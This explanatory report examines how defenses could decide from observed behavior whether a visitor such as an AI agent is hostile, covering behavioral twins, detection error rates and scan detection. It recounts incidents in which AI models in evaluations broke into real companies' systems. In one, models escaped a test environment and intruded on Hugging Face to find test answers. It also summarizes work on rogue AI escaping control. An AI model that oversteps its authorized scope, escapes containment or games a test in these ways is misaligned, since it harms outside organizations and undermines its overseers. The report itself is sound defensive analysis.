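# Defining hostile behavior as a trigger for AI defenses

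## What it means for a defense to be triggered by behavior

A behavior-triggered defense is a security measure that acts against a program because of what the program does. A mild example is a mail server that stops answering an address after ten wrong passwords. Interest in stronger defenses has grown because of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step network break-in, a result that Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite in a study of how to detect such attackers. Some proposed defenses would damage an attacking agent or disable the machine it runs on. Hardly anyone would accept doing this to harmless programs, so these defenses must be restricted to hostile ones, which requires a definition of hostility that software can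 apply.

In this report, a visitor is any program or agent whose conduct a defense observes, whatever its purpose. The trigger is the rule for deciding, from a visitor's conduct, whether to act against it. The countermeasure is what the defense does once the trigger fires, from slowing the visitor down to disabling its machine. As a working definition, a visitor is hostile if it acts without authorization (permission from someone entitled to give it) and on behalf of someone who means to harm the defended system or its users.

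### Why the restriction sits outside the capability

Software that can disable a criminal's computer can also disable a hospital's. It gets in through a flaw in some program or with a stolen password, then stops processes, deletes files or overwrites the disk. None of these steps depends on who owns the computer or what it is for. Some attack tools work only on a single version of a single product, but criminals and hospitals run much of the same software. This kind of capability is target-agnostic, meaning that it works equally well on hostile and non-hostile targets. Any restriction to hostile targets therefore has to be a condition that someone places on its use.

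The AI developer Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two products differ in who can use them and how users' requests are filtered.

The same problem arises on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organization RAND. Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do on short notice about an AI system that had escaped human control, was spreading across the world's computers and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Besides nuclear electromagnetic pulses and an internet shutdown, he examined "hunter/killer AI", a program that would spread from system to system, find the rogue AI and remove it. Such a program would need the skill to break into new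 systems and stay there, enough power to eradicate an adaptable opponent, and either human control or reliable alignment with human aims.

Vermeer takes the offensive skill for granted, because a rogue AI of this sort would presumably have it already. He doubts that a hunter/killer AI can be both powerful and controlled. A tightly constrained one might lose to an unconstrained opponent, though it could have whole data centers to run on while the rogue AI scrounged for computing power. He judges AI tools more likely to work than the pulses or the shutdown, but calls them highly speculative and warns that the hunter/killer could itself escape control or give the rogue AI new weaknesses to exploit.

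Vermeer does not specify how the hunter/killer would recognize its target. This matters less for "digital vermin", the other AI tool in his paper, which would copy themselves onto machines and use up computing power on useless calculations, leaving less for every other program. A hunter/killer has to pick out one program and spare the rest. Vermeer defines a rogue AI as a system responsible for a loss of control, which means operating outside human control in ways that neither developers nor users intended. That definition is little help to a program that has just arrived on an unfamiliar computer, because it cannot tell from the files there what the developers and users intended.

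### Lists of enemies and rules about conduct

A condition on using a defense can refer to who the target is or to what it does. Armies have long used both. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for military lawyers, the US military's standing rules let a competent authority declare a force hostile. Troops may then engage its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or are out of action through wounds or sickness. Against everyone else, conduct triggers the right of self-defense. That conduct can be a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of imminent force).

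In computing, the counterpart of the declaration is a list of identity features: names, addresses, credentials, and the signatures antivirus software uses to recognize known malicious files. A list is quick to check and easy to audit, but it can't identify an attacker nobody has seen before. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that signature methods work only if someone has already observed the threat and it still looks the same. They describe a malware family, PROMPTFLUX, that prompts a language model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour, so any list of its file signatures is out of date within an hour. Lists also fail when an intruder uses stolen credentials, because the intruder then matches the entry for a legitimate user.

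Behavior is an appealing trigger because even an unknown attacker has to make connections and issue commands. A defender can record these actions, along with their timing and volume, without knowing the visitor's name or origin. A hunter/killer sent after a rogue AI would probably depend on behavior as well. The government would already have identified the rogue AI as the threat, but once the rogue AI had altered its own code, a fingerprint of the original would miss the copies.

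Military experience is a reason not to expect too much of behavioral triggers. Under the US rules, whether force is imminent depends on "all facts and circumstances" known at the time, and "imminent" need not mean immediate, so someone still has to make a judgment. Gaston (2017) quotes an investigator who called the way US troops in particular applied self-defense and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties from 2011 to 2012. She also argues that a very narrow view of self-defense, common among European states, leaves soldiers less able to respond to ambiguous or indirect threats and puts them and the civilians they protect at greater risk. The people who made these errors were trained and on the scene, and they had more context than a log file provides.

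### Five visitors to one server

Suppose a company runs a server that holds its customers' accounts and orders. In one week it receives these visitors:

- A criminal's agent looks for a way in, tries leaked passwords and means to copy the customer database for sale.
- A university's research scanner, a program that probes large parts of the internet to measure it, connects, records which services answer and moves on. The company never agreed to this, and the university wishes it no harm.
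- A penetration tester, hired by the company to attack the server and report its weaknesses, does much of what the criminal's agent does.
- A customer's AI agent logs in with the customer's password to compare prices and place orders, fast and sometimes clumsily.
- An AI developer's test agent has the task of attacking a fictional company inside a sealed network. The network has a gap, and the agent is attacking the real server by mistake.

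Several cases like the test agent's are on record. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. In another exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data.

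None of this fits the working meaning of "hostile" well. The test agent has no authorization and does real damage, but nobody sent it to do harm. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mostly to operational failure. In September 2026, after a closer study, it also blamed the models for misreading evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing the task recklessly, but it found no goal beyond the exercise. A reckless agent with a careless owner is different from an agent whose owner wants the customer database.

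The definition could leave out intent and count every unauthorized visitor as hostile. It would then cover both the test agent and the university's scanner, which has no permission either. Requiring damage as well would exclude the scanner, but the defense would have to wait until the damage had begun. If the definition keeps intent, the defense should not activate while the test agent copies the accounts. The choice hardly matters for blocking the connection, since the company wants any intruder out. But it matters a good deal for disabling the machine at the other end, because that machine belongs to a developer who would have stopped the test if anyone had called. The developer, Anthropic, halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

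The defender may also be unable to tell which case it faces. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, the company's staff reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, called the intruder an attacker and said that the model behind it was still unknown and that the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had broken out of a test environment and gone looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's detailed record of the intruder's conduct had not shown that it came from another company's test.

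### From observation to countermeasure

Every behavioral trigger starts from observation. The company's server logs connections, login attempts, requests and commands. The trigger can't use anything the logs don't record, including what the visitor does elsewhere and why it came. Software extracts features from the logs that it can count or compare, and a rule combines them, often into a score. When the score reaches a set threshold, the trigger fires and the countermeasure follows.

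As an invented example, let the company score each visitor over the last ten minutes by

s = f + 5a + 50d,

where f is the number of failed logins, a is the number of requests for pages that only administrators use, and d is 1 if the visitor has touched a decoy and 0 otherwise. A decoy is a fake service, file or credential that no legitimate user has reason to touch. The trigger fires when s reaches 20. A criminal's agent with 12 failed logins and 4 requests for administrators' pages scores 32, and the trigger fires. A customer's agent that retries an outdated password 25 times scores 25, and the trigger fires on it too. Raising the threshold to 30 spares the customer and still catches the criminal, until the criminal's agent spreads its attempts over a day and never scores above 6. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacking agents to do this systematically, and to work through the same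 legitimate tools as the AI agents that companies deploy for their own administration.

Real triggers have the same parts but are more complex. At Hugging Face, a language model sorted incoming security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and the correlation between several signals exposed the break-in. People then closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These countermeasures all stayed inside the company's own systems, so a false alarm would have made extra work for Hugging Face but would not have harmed anyone outside it.

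### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe how well a trigger performs. Suppose 10,000 visitors reach the server in a month and someone later establishes which were hostile. The counts are again invented.

| | Hostile | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Trigger does not fire | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| All visitors | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of hostile visitors on which the trigger fires, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign visitors on which it fires, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The base rate is the share of all visitors that are hostile, here 1%. Precision is the share of firings in which the visitor was hostile, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. Although the trigger fires on only 2% of benign visitors, they would receive more than two thirds of this month's countermeasures. Precision falls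 further as hostile visitors become rarer.

Published figures often measure something other than the false positive rate or the precision. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. This is a share of all sessions, equivalent to the 288 in 10,000 in the table. Readers can't calculate either measure from it without also knowing how many of the sessions were harmful.

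Whether behavior counts as hostile or benign depends on the definition. Under the working meaning, which includes intent, the test agent is benign, so a trigger that fires while the agent copies the customer database is a false positive. If the definition leaves out intent, the same firing is a correct detection, and every scan by the university that doesn't set off the trigger is a miss. Two vendors using different definitions could therefore report very different error rates for identical software on identical traffic.

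### What a usable definition has to do

A definition of hostility has to refer to something the defender can observe while there is still time to act. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Anthropic's first report covered three organizations, and the two that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic sent the notices on July 27.

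The definition also has to separate hostile visitors from benign ones. This is impossible when the two are behavioral twins, which are programs with the same behavioral features but different identities. The penetration tester and the criminal's agent come close to this by design, because a good penetration test resembles a real attack.

A behavioral trigger has to work even against people who know the rule. A criminal who has learned it can stay under the threshold. He can also try to make someone else cross the threshold, for instance by sending his probes through a competitor's hijacked machine so that the countermeasure hits that machine.

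The definition must also exclude the defender. When Hugging Face's staff submitted an intruder's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because the text of an attack looks the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. The staff completed the analysis on a model they ran themselves. A hunter/killer AI would face a harder problem because it would itself break into computers without their owners' permission, establish itself there and delete other software. A conduct rule written to catch a rogue AI would very likely catch the hunter/killer AI too.

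## Why two programs that act alike cannot be told apart by their actions

A penetration tester and a criminal can send the same commands to the same server. A trigger that checks only commands must then fire on both or on neither. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a short formal version of this argument and tests it in a different setting. Its aim is to detect AI agents that employees run on company laptops without approval, and to distinguish them from ordinary scripts and developer tools.

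### The twin argument

Canale and Soulis describe a running program p by the pair x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)). The identity part, ι, contains every string that names a piece of software or a service, such as a product name, a publisher's signature, a host name or an address range. The behavior part, β, contains everything else a monitor can observe: the other programs p starts, the files it touches, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Programs a and b are behavioral twins when β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

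A detector f whose output depends only on β receives the same input for both twins, so f(a) = f(b). If a is an AI agent and b is not, f either misses a or wrongly flags b. Canale and Soulis call the statement trivial and say that this is its point. Tuning the detector doesn't help, because its input is still the same for both programs. Adding randomness doesn't help either, because the detector then flags both twins with the same probability.

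Two programs that act alike are easy to make. In one example, a script keeps a connection open to an AI provider and passes commands to a shell, the program that executes typed commands. If the script connects to a public catalog of software packages instead, it becomes an ordinary automation script that still keeps a connection open and passes commands to a shell.

### From AI agents to hostile visitors

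The argument also holds if a is not an AI agent. If a is a hostile visitor, b is a benign one, and β(a) = β(b), then f(a) = f(b). A trigger that depends only on behavior will therefore either miss the hostile visitor or fire on the benign one.

This matters only if such pairs of programs exist, and penetration testing is meant to produce them. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) describes the testers as authorized evaluators who mimic real-world attacks. The *red team* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate" an adversary's attack. Under both definitions, the testers act as attackers would and differ from them only in being authorized.

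The twins are harder to tell apart when the question is whether a visitor is hostile than when it is whether a program is an AI agent. Canale and Soulis can use the name of the remote service, because a program that talks to an AI provider and runs a shell is probably an agent. Hostility depends on permission and on the purpose of whoever sent the visitor. Neither is part of β, and ι offers at best a clue. A criminal using the penetration tester's stolen credentials can match the tester in both β and ι, so even a detector that reads everything has to treat them alike.

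Canale and Soulis nearly make this point themselves. The agents on company laptops do what their users ask, with their users' permissions, so the question is whether the company has authorized the tool. Canale and Soulis call authorization "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour".

A trigger can't distinguish two programs that act alike until it fires, even if they act differently later. For example, a criminal's agent and a university's research scanner may both begin by checking which services respond, and a trigger that fires at this stage can't tell them apart.

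A reasonable objection is that a criminal has to do something most visitors never do in order to cause harm. If he behaves exactly like a customer, he places orders and never gets the database. This seems right, and it limits the problem to benign visitors with a reason to do what attackers do, though there are still quite a few of them. A backup program copies the whole database every night, an administrator may reset a hundred passwords in an afternoon, and a misdirected test agent carries out a real attack.

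### The test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents, most of which contacted a real AI service with an invalid key while sending harmless commands to a shell. They added three AI components that are not agents by themselves and nine benign workloads. Three of the workloads were twins made from the agents' own scripts, five were developer tasks such as downloading and compiling code, and one was a loop of version-control commands that had inherited a setting typical of AI tools. Everything ran on one Windows laptop, five times with ordinary user rights and five times as administrator.

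They compared two behavioral rules with their own program, Agent Detector. The interpreter rule flags a script-running program that has started a shell and has an open connection on the port for encrypted web traffic. The any-process rule applies the same test to every program. Agent Detector also reads the identity of the remote service. These were the majority outcomes over five runs with ordinary user rights:

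| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins. Any rule that ignores identity and flags the original agents would also flag their twins, so this result adds little evidence. The fourth false positive, npm install, is more informative because nobody had designed it to resemble an agent. Developers routinely use this command to fetch JavaScript packages. It downloads over an encrypted connection and runs installation scripts in a shell. Elsewhere on the laptop, the any-process rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer.

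Canale and Soulis acknowledge that Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its accuracy. They had corrected the program after it failed on some of the same workloads, and it caught two of the agents in only three runs out of five. Identity also helps only when the defender recognizes the name. In a separate robustness test, the program missed an agent because the agent reached its model through a relay that was not in the program's catalog.

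The sample is too small to rank the detectors. Of the programs the interpreter rule flagged, 69% were agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 91%. That share also depends on how many twins the experimenters chose to include. Without the three twins, each behavioral rule flagged one benign workload in six.

### When behavior only partly overlaps

Most pairs of visitors are not exact twins, so it helps to compare whole populations. Let B be the probability distribution of behavior among benign visitors and H the distribution among hostile ones. A standard measure of how far apart they are is the total variation distance, which *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) defines as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

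TV(B, H) = max over A of |H(A) − B(A)|.

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no behavior in common.

A trigger amounts to a choice of A, the set of behaviors on which it fires. Its detection rate is H(A) and its false positive rate is B(A). The gap between them can't be larger than the largest gap for any event, so

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(B, H).

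*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies the same inequality to attacks on the privacy of training data and notes that it holds for any policy the attacker uses. If every hostile visitor has a benign twin that acts the same way, and each twin makes up the same share of its own population, the distance is 0 and the trigger fires on both populations at the same rate.

Suppose that the company's server can distinguish three patterns of conduct, with these invented frequencies:

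| Conduct | Benign visitors | Hostile visitors | Hostile minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| Probing | 0.08 | 0.30 | +0.22 |
| Password guessing | 0.02 | 0.50 | +0.48 |

The gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate is largest when the trigger fires on every pattern that is more common among hostile visitors, here probing and password guessing. The gap is then 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which is the total variation distance and the maximum for any trigger that uses only these three patterns. Firing on password guessing alone gives a gap of 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48.

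For a damaging countermeasure, even this bound is far too loose. Suppose the company will accept a false positive rate of 0.1%. The inequality would allow a detection rate of 70.1%, but the trigger can reach only 2.5%. Password guessing is 25 times as common among hostile visitors as among benign ones, and neither of the other patterns has a higher ratio, so the detection rate can never be more than 25 times the false positive rate. The trigger reaches that limit if it fires on one in twenty cases of password guessing, which gives a false positive rate of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 and a detection rate of 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025.

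This also happens outside invented examples. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) examines tests for whether a record was in a model's training data. In one set of calculations, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the total variation bound allowed a detection rate of about 10%, but the best possible test reached only a little over 0.2%.

### Richer observations

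The total variation distance depends on what the defender records. Suppose the company also starts to log the speed of probing, and finds that slow probing has a frequency of 0.07 among benign visitors and 0.05 among hostile ones, while fast probing has frequencies of 0.01 and 0.25. A trigger that fires on fast probing and password guessing has a detection rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.03. The gap between the two rates has grown only from 0.70 to 0.72, but the trigger now fires on benign visitors less than a third as often. Recording extra detail can never reduce the distance, because a trigger can be designed to ignore it.

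The best reply to the twin argument is that real agents differ from real scripts in ways Canale and Soulis's two rules ignore, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives. They accept this and leave a stronger behavioral detector to future work.

Sometimes the missing information is already in the records. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for games and other tasks, along with checks meant to detect when a program's assumptions stopped holding. When the researchers changed the environment in the arcade game Seaquest, the checks missed 52% of the resulting failures. Most misses disappeared when the researchers added checks on 32 more relations among the recorded variables, even when they picked the relations at random.

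The same study shows how a sensitive monitor can detect the wrong thing. A general monitor that learned what normal runs looked like missed only 5% of the Seaquest failures. It also raised the alarm in 69% of cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked, because it detected change whether or not the change was harmful. A trigger that fires on unusual visitors would likewise raise false alarms about customers who have just bought a new AI agent.

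In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) directly tested richer behavioral features for AI agents. They recorded the network traffic of 3,114 agent runs covering 20 tasks. Seventeen tasks were ordinary work, such as fixing bugs or answering questions, and three were misuse: writing attack code, trying to escape a restricted environment, and breaking into a web application. They trained 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on features such as the direction, timing and length of data packets. They masked network addresses and other identifying fields, which makes this close to a test of behavior alone.

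All 13 methods classified more than 90% of the 209 test runs correctly, but 189 of the runs were benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would have scored 90.4%. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network first developed to recognize websites from encrypted traffic, caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged about two of the 189, a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 1.1%. The gap of 0.84 between those rates suggests that malicious and benign runs in this collection mostly did not act alike. The estimate is rough, though, because each of the 20 malicious runs changes the detection rate by five percentage points.

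Detection depended heavily on the kind of misuse. Four methods caught nearly all the break-ins but none of the runs in the other two misuse tasks. Li and colleagues explain that scanning a website and injecting commands into it produce distinctive traffic, while attack code differs from ordinary code mainly in its content, which encryption hides. Several other methods did fairly well on all three tasks, so even the less visible kinds of misuse left some trace.

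A company defending its server would have less data than Li and colleagues, who recorded traffic on the agent's side. Their recordings included the agent's exchanges with its language model, which the attacked server never sees. In a related test of eight methods for distinguishing five kinds of work, leaving out those exchanges lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points. The test runs also came from the same 20 tasks as the training runs, so the results don't show how well the methods would work on a new kind of attack.

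The labels are a bigger problem, because none of the 416 misuse runs in the collection was hostile by the working definition. Li and colleagues ran the attacks themselves in isolated containers, and the web application was Juice Shop, which is made for practice. Nobody attacked anything without permission or meant any harm. Deep Fingerprinting learned to recognize attack techniques, which is useful, but penetration testers use those techniques too. A benchmark for hostility would need the same attacks with and without permission. A method that uses only behavior could tell them apart only if unauthorized attackers happened to work differently from authorized ones.

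### Cohen's undecidability proof

An older impossibility result is easy to confuse with the twin argument. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. He proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus.

Suppose a procedure, D, could correctly decide whether any program is a virus. One could then write a program that first runs D on its own code. If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects another file, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

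The difficulty here is predicting what code will do. Once a monitor has observed a program infecting a file, it no longer has to predict anything. The twin argument still applies, because the defender may have a complete record of what two visitors did and still not know which of them had permission. Even perfect prediction of every program's behavior, which is impossible, would not solve this problem.

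Cohen's definition of a virus also covers harmless programs. He described a compression virus that asks the user's permission, shrinks a program file to save space and attaches itself to the file. Software can record that someone clicked "yes", but that record doesn't show whether the person was entitled to agree on behalf of the computer's owner.

Cohen observed that a virus uses the same system services as other programs, so detecting one by its behavior requires a definition of legitimate use. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition. Cohen concluded that behavioral detection is also undecidable, because the compiler acts as a virus only on certain inputs, and a detector would have to recognize those inputs by their appearance. But even if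 a company could predict every use of a program, it would still have to decide which uses are legitimate.

The two results also require different remedies. Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice despite the impossibility result. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review further undecidable problems, such as finding malicious behavior that waits for a particular condition, and also discuss practical approaches. Cohen suggested tolerating some false alarms and missed viruses. Better analysis of code can reduce these errors. To reduce errors on twins, the defender needs information from outside the visitors' conduct, such as a record of whom the company has hired to attack it.

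### Whom the trigger selects

A behavioral trigger narrows the use of a target-agnostic countermeasure. A rule against probing and password guessing does not affect visitors who never probe the server or guess passwords. Among those who do, however, neither the rule nor the countermeasure distinguishes hostile visitors from benign ones.

In the example with three patterns, suppose 100 of 10,000 visitors are hostile. A trigger that fires only on password guessing selects 50 hostile visitors and 198 benign ones, and a countermeasure that disables machines would disable all 248. The rule "Disable any machine that guesses passwords" is precise, and software can apply it consistently, but it would also disable the laptop of the penetration tester, whom the company hired to do this work.

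## Scanning and crawling as a sign of hostility

An attacker who doesn't know a network has to find out what is on it before breaking in. The criminal's agent may therefore begin as the university's scanner does, with a port scan, which is a search for machines and services that answer. Ports are numbered entry points on a machine, and each service listens on one of them, usually 443 for encrypted web pages and 22 for remote login. To open a connection, a program sends a short message called a SYN. An open port answers with a SYN-ACK and a closed port with a reset. Because this answer shows whether the port is open, most scanners never complete the connection. *Dendritic Cells for SYN Scan Detection* (2010) points out that such a scan leaves no trace in normal system logs. To detect it, the company has to record the individual packets that reach its network.

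A web crawler completes the connection, requests a page, collects the links on it and requests the linked pages in turn. The server logs the crawler's address, the page and time of each request, and the name the crawler sends with it, such as GPTBot for the crawler that gathers training data for OpenAI. A person reading the site leaves the same kinds of entries, but fewer.

Scans are extremely common. *Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis et al., 2024) covers ten years of scans recorded by a network telescope, a block of unused addresses that nobody has an ordinary reason to contact. The telescope received 11 million scanning packets a day in 2015 and 345 million a day in 2024. It covered about 71,500 addresses on average, so each address received very roughly 4,800 packets a day in 2024.

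### The threshold random walk

Ordinary visitors mostly follow a link or a name to a machine that exists. Scanners try addresses without knowing which ones will respond, so most of their attempts fail. Jung, Paxson and colleagues used this difference to build a detector, the threshold random walk, in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004).

The detector considers a visitor's first attempt to connect to each new address on the network and compares two hypotheses. If the visitor is benign, each attempt succeeds with probability θ₀. If it is a scanner, each attempt succeeds with a lower probability, θ₁. After outcomes Y₁, …, Yₙ, the likelihood ratio is

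Λ = product over i of P(Yᵢ | scanner) / P(Yᵢ | benign).

Jung and colleagues set θ₀ to 0.8 and θ₁ to 0.2. A failure then multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a success multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The ratio starts at 1 and rises or falls with each result until it reaches one of two thresholds.

The thresholds depend only on the error rates the defender will accept. For a detection rate β of 99% and a false positive rate α of 1%, the upper threshold is β/α = 99 and the lower one is (1 − β)/(1 − α), or about 0.0101. A visitor whose ratio reaches 99 counts as a scanner, and one whose ratio falls to 0.0101 counts as benign. Between the two thresholds, the detector waits for another attempt. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64 and a fourth raises it to 256, so four failures are enough to classify a visitor as a scanner.

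Suppose that the company has 256 addresses and runs web servers on 12 of them. The criminal's agent and the university's scanner both try addresses at random, while a supplier's program contacts servers it has used before. This is one way the attempts could go, with the ratio after each:

| Attempt | Criminal's agent | University's scanner | Supplier's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails: 4 | fails: 4 | succeeds: 1/4 |
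| 2 | fails: 16 | succeeds: 1 | succeeds: 1/16 |
| 3 | fails: 64 | fails: 4 | succeeds: 1/64 |
| 4 | fails: 256, scanner | fails: 16 | succeeds: 1/256, benign |
| 5 | | fails: 64 | |
| 6 | | fails: 256, scanner | |

The university's scanner lasted two attempts longer only because it happened to hit a live server. Both visitors had the same 82% chance of failing their first four attempts.

Watching the criminal and the university for longer wouldn't help the company tell them apart. The ratio of 256 compares scanners with visitors who aren't scanning. To compare these two scanners, the company would divide the probability that the criminal's next attempt fails by the probability that the university's does. Both are about 0.95, so each attempt multiplies this second ratio by 1, leaving it at 1 even after a thousand attempts.

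The detector measures how well a visitor knows the network, so a criminal who works from a list of the company's live servers will connect successfully four times and pass as benign. Jung and colleagues note that an attacker could also mix connections to known servers into a scan to keep the ratio down.

### Tests at two laboratories

Jung and colleagues tested the detector on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, it caught all 122 scanners that the laboratory's existing rule had found. The existing rule flagged visitors after they had tried 20 addresses, while the new detector needed four on average. Among 2,811 benign hosts that had contacted at least four addresses, it wrongly flagged 33 (1.2%), of which 29 were web crawlers and proxies (machines that forward many users' requests). The second laboratory had only 96 benign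 hosts that had contacted that many addresses, and the detector flagged none of them.

These error rates are for detecting scans and give little information about hostility. Jung and colleagues had no independent record of who the visitors were. Where they had no other evidence against a host, they classed it as benign if fewer than 80% of the addresses it tried had failed to respond, and as a suspected scanner otherwise. They admit that this makes their argument "nearly circular", because the detector uses the same property. A university's scanner would have been classed as a suspect, and flagging it would have counted as a success. They treat whether scanning by search engines is benign as a policy decision for each site.

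### Who scans the internet

More recent studies have tried to identify the scanners. Several rely on GreyNoise, a company that records scans of its sensors around the world and labels the addresses they come from. Griffioen and colleagues used its data to pick out institutional scanners, meaning universities, research institutes and companies such as Censys that announce their scans. These made up 0.16% of the sources but sent 32.6% of the packets, while home connections made up 55% of the sources and sent 23%.

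*The Good, the Bad, and the Scanned* (Koursiounis, 2024) analyzed two months of network telescope traffic and attributed about half of it to 40 to 44 known scanners. *I Know Who You Scanned Last Summer* (Mayer, Schramm and colleagues, 2024) analyzed eight months of traffic to six decoy machines on different continents and traced 30.3% of it to 43 organizations.

| Study | Packets from known organizations | How the study recognized them |
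|---|---|---|
| Griffioen and colleagues | 32.6% | GreyNoise's data and the organizations' own announcements |
| Koursiounis | about 51% | published address lists and GreyNoise's data |
| Mayer and colleagues | 30.3% | words such as "scan", "university" and "research" in the names of hosts, networks and companies |

A few large organizations send most of this traffic. Griffioen and colleagues found that universities scan much more slowly than the big security companies and cover only a few ports. Of the 47 scanning routines that Mayer and colleagues identified, 19 belonged to organizations that scan as part of a security service.

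None of the three studies reports what share of scanning is malicious, and that share would be hard to calculate. *Cloud Watching* (2023) reports that GreyNoise classified 78% of the scanning addresses it encountered in 2022 as "unknown". The study calls visitors "attackers" only if it could verify their malicious intent, for instance because they sent a malicious payload. It acknowledges that this definition leaves out people who scan now and attack later. A company that waited for a malicious payload before triggering its defenses would be responding to an attempted intrusion rather than a scan.

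### What makes a scanner "benign"

GreyNoise calls an address benign if it belongs to a legitimate company, university, search engine or researcher that GreyNoise has judged not to be malicious, and if there is a way to opt out of the scans. The label overrides any malicious conduct GreyNoise has recorded from the address. In an example from the company's documentation, a scanner that tries the username and password "admin" on a remote-login service counts as malicious if the source is unknown, but not if it is known to be benign.

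Benign and malicious scanners can behave the same way, and GreyNoise tells them apart by looking up who runs them. This seems sensible, especially since GreyNoise audits the organizations and can withdraw the "benign" label. But a trigger that exempts "benign scanners" then depends on the scanner's identity.

A scanner can also look malicious because of who appears to run it. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners* (2025) examined four especially active sources. Three were in commercial hosting networks "without research context", which the study took as a sign of malicious activity. The study also found that 58% of all scanning sources in hosting networks belonged to one company, Alpha Strike Labs, which sells research scanning. GreyNoise names the company as an example of a benign scanner. A defender who had never heard of it would have seen only an unexplained scanner on rented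 machines.

Lists of scanners are also incomplete. Scanning organizations often keep their addresses secret so that nobody distorts their results, according to *Attacker Profiling Through Analysis of Attack Patterns in Geographically Distributed Honeypots* (2023). A list's contents also depend on where its maker monitors traffic. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) compared three network telescopes and found that one recorded about 766,000 scanning addresses that the other two did not, while only 5,873 addresses appeared at all three. Griffioen and colleagues add that scanners other than the institutional ones rarely come back, so many of the addresses on a blocklist have stopped scanning by the time it reaches its users.

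Recognizing the scanning software doesn't show whether a scan is hostile either. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024) attributed 35% of internet-wide TCP scanning packets in early 2024 to ZMap, a free tool that academics, security companies and criminals all use. So GreyNoise labels scanning tools "unknown".

### Crawlers and robots.txt

Crawling looks like a more promising criterion because website owners have a standard way to say what they don't want crawled. In 1994 the software developer Martijn Koster proposed that sites publish a text file, robots.txt, listing the pages crawlers should not visit. Three quarters of the top websites now have one, according to Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt* (2026). Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, describes the file as a request, since it can't stop a crawler that ignores it.

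AI has made crawling a bigger burden. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reports that visits from AI crawlers rose by more than 60% in twelve months. Many website owners have used robots.txt files to ask these crawlers to stay away. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* checked the 10,000 most popular websites and retrieved robots.txt from 6,368. Of these, 16.8% excluded GPTBot and 17.8% excluded CCBot, the crawler for the nonprofit web archive Common Crawl. Only 6.7% excluded OAI-SearchBot, which serves OpenAI's search function.

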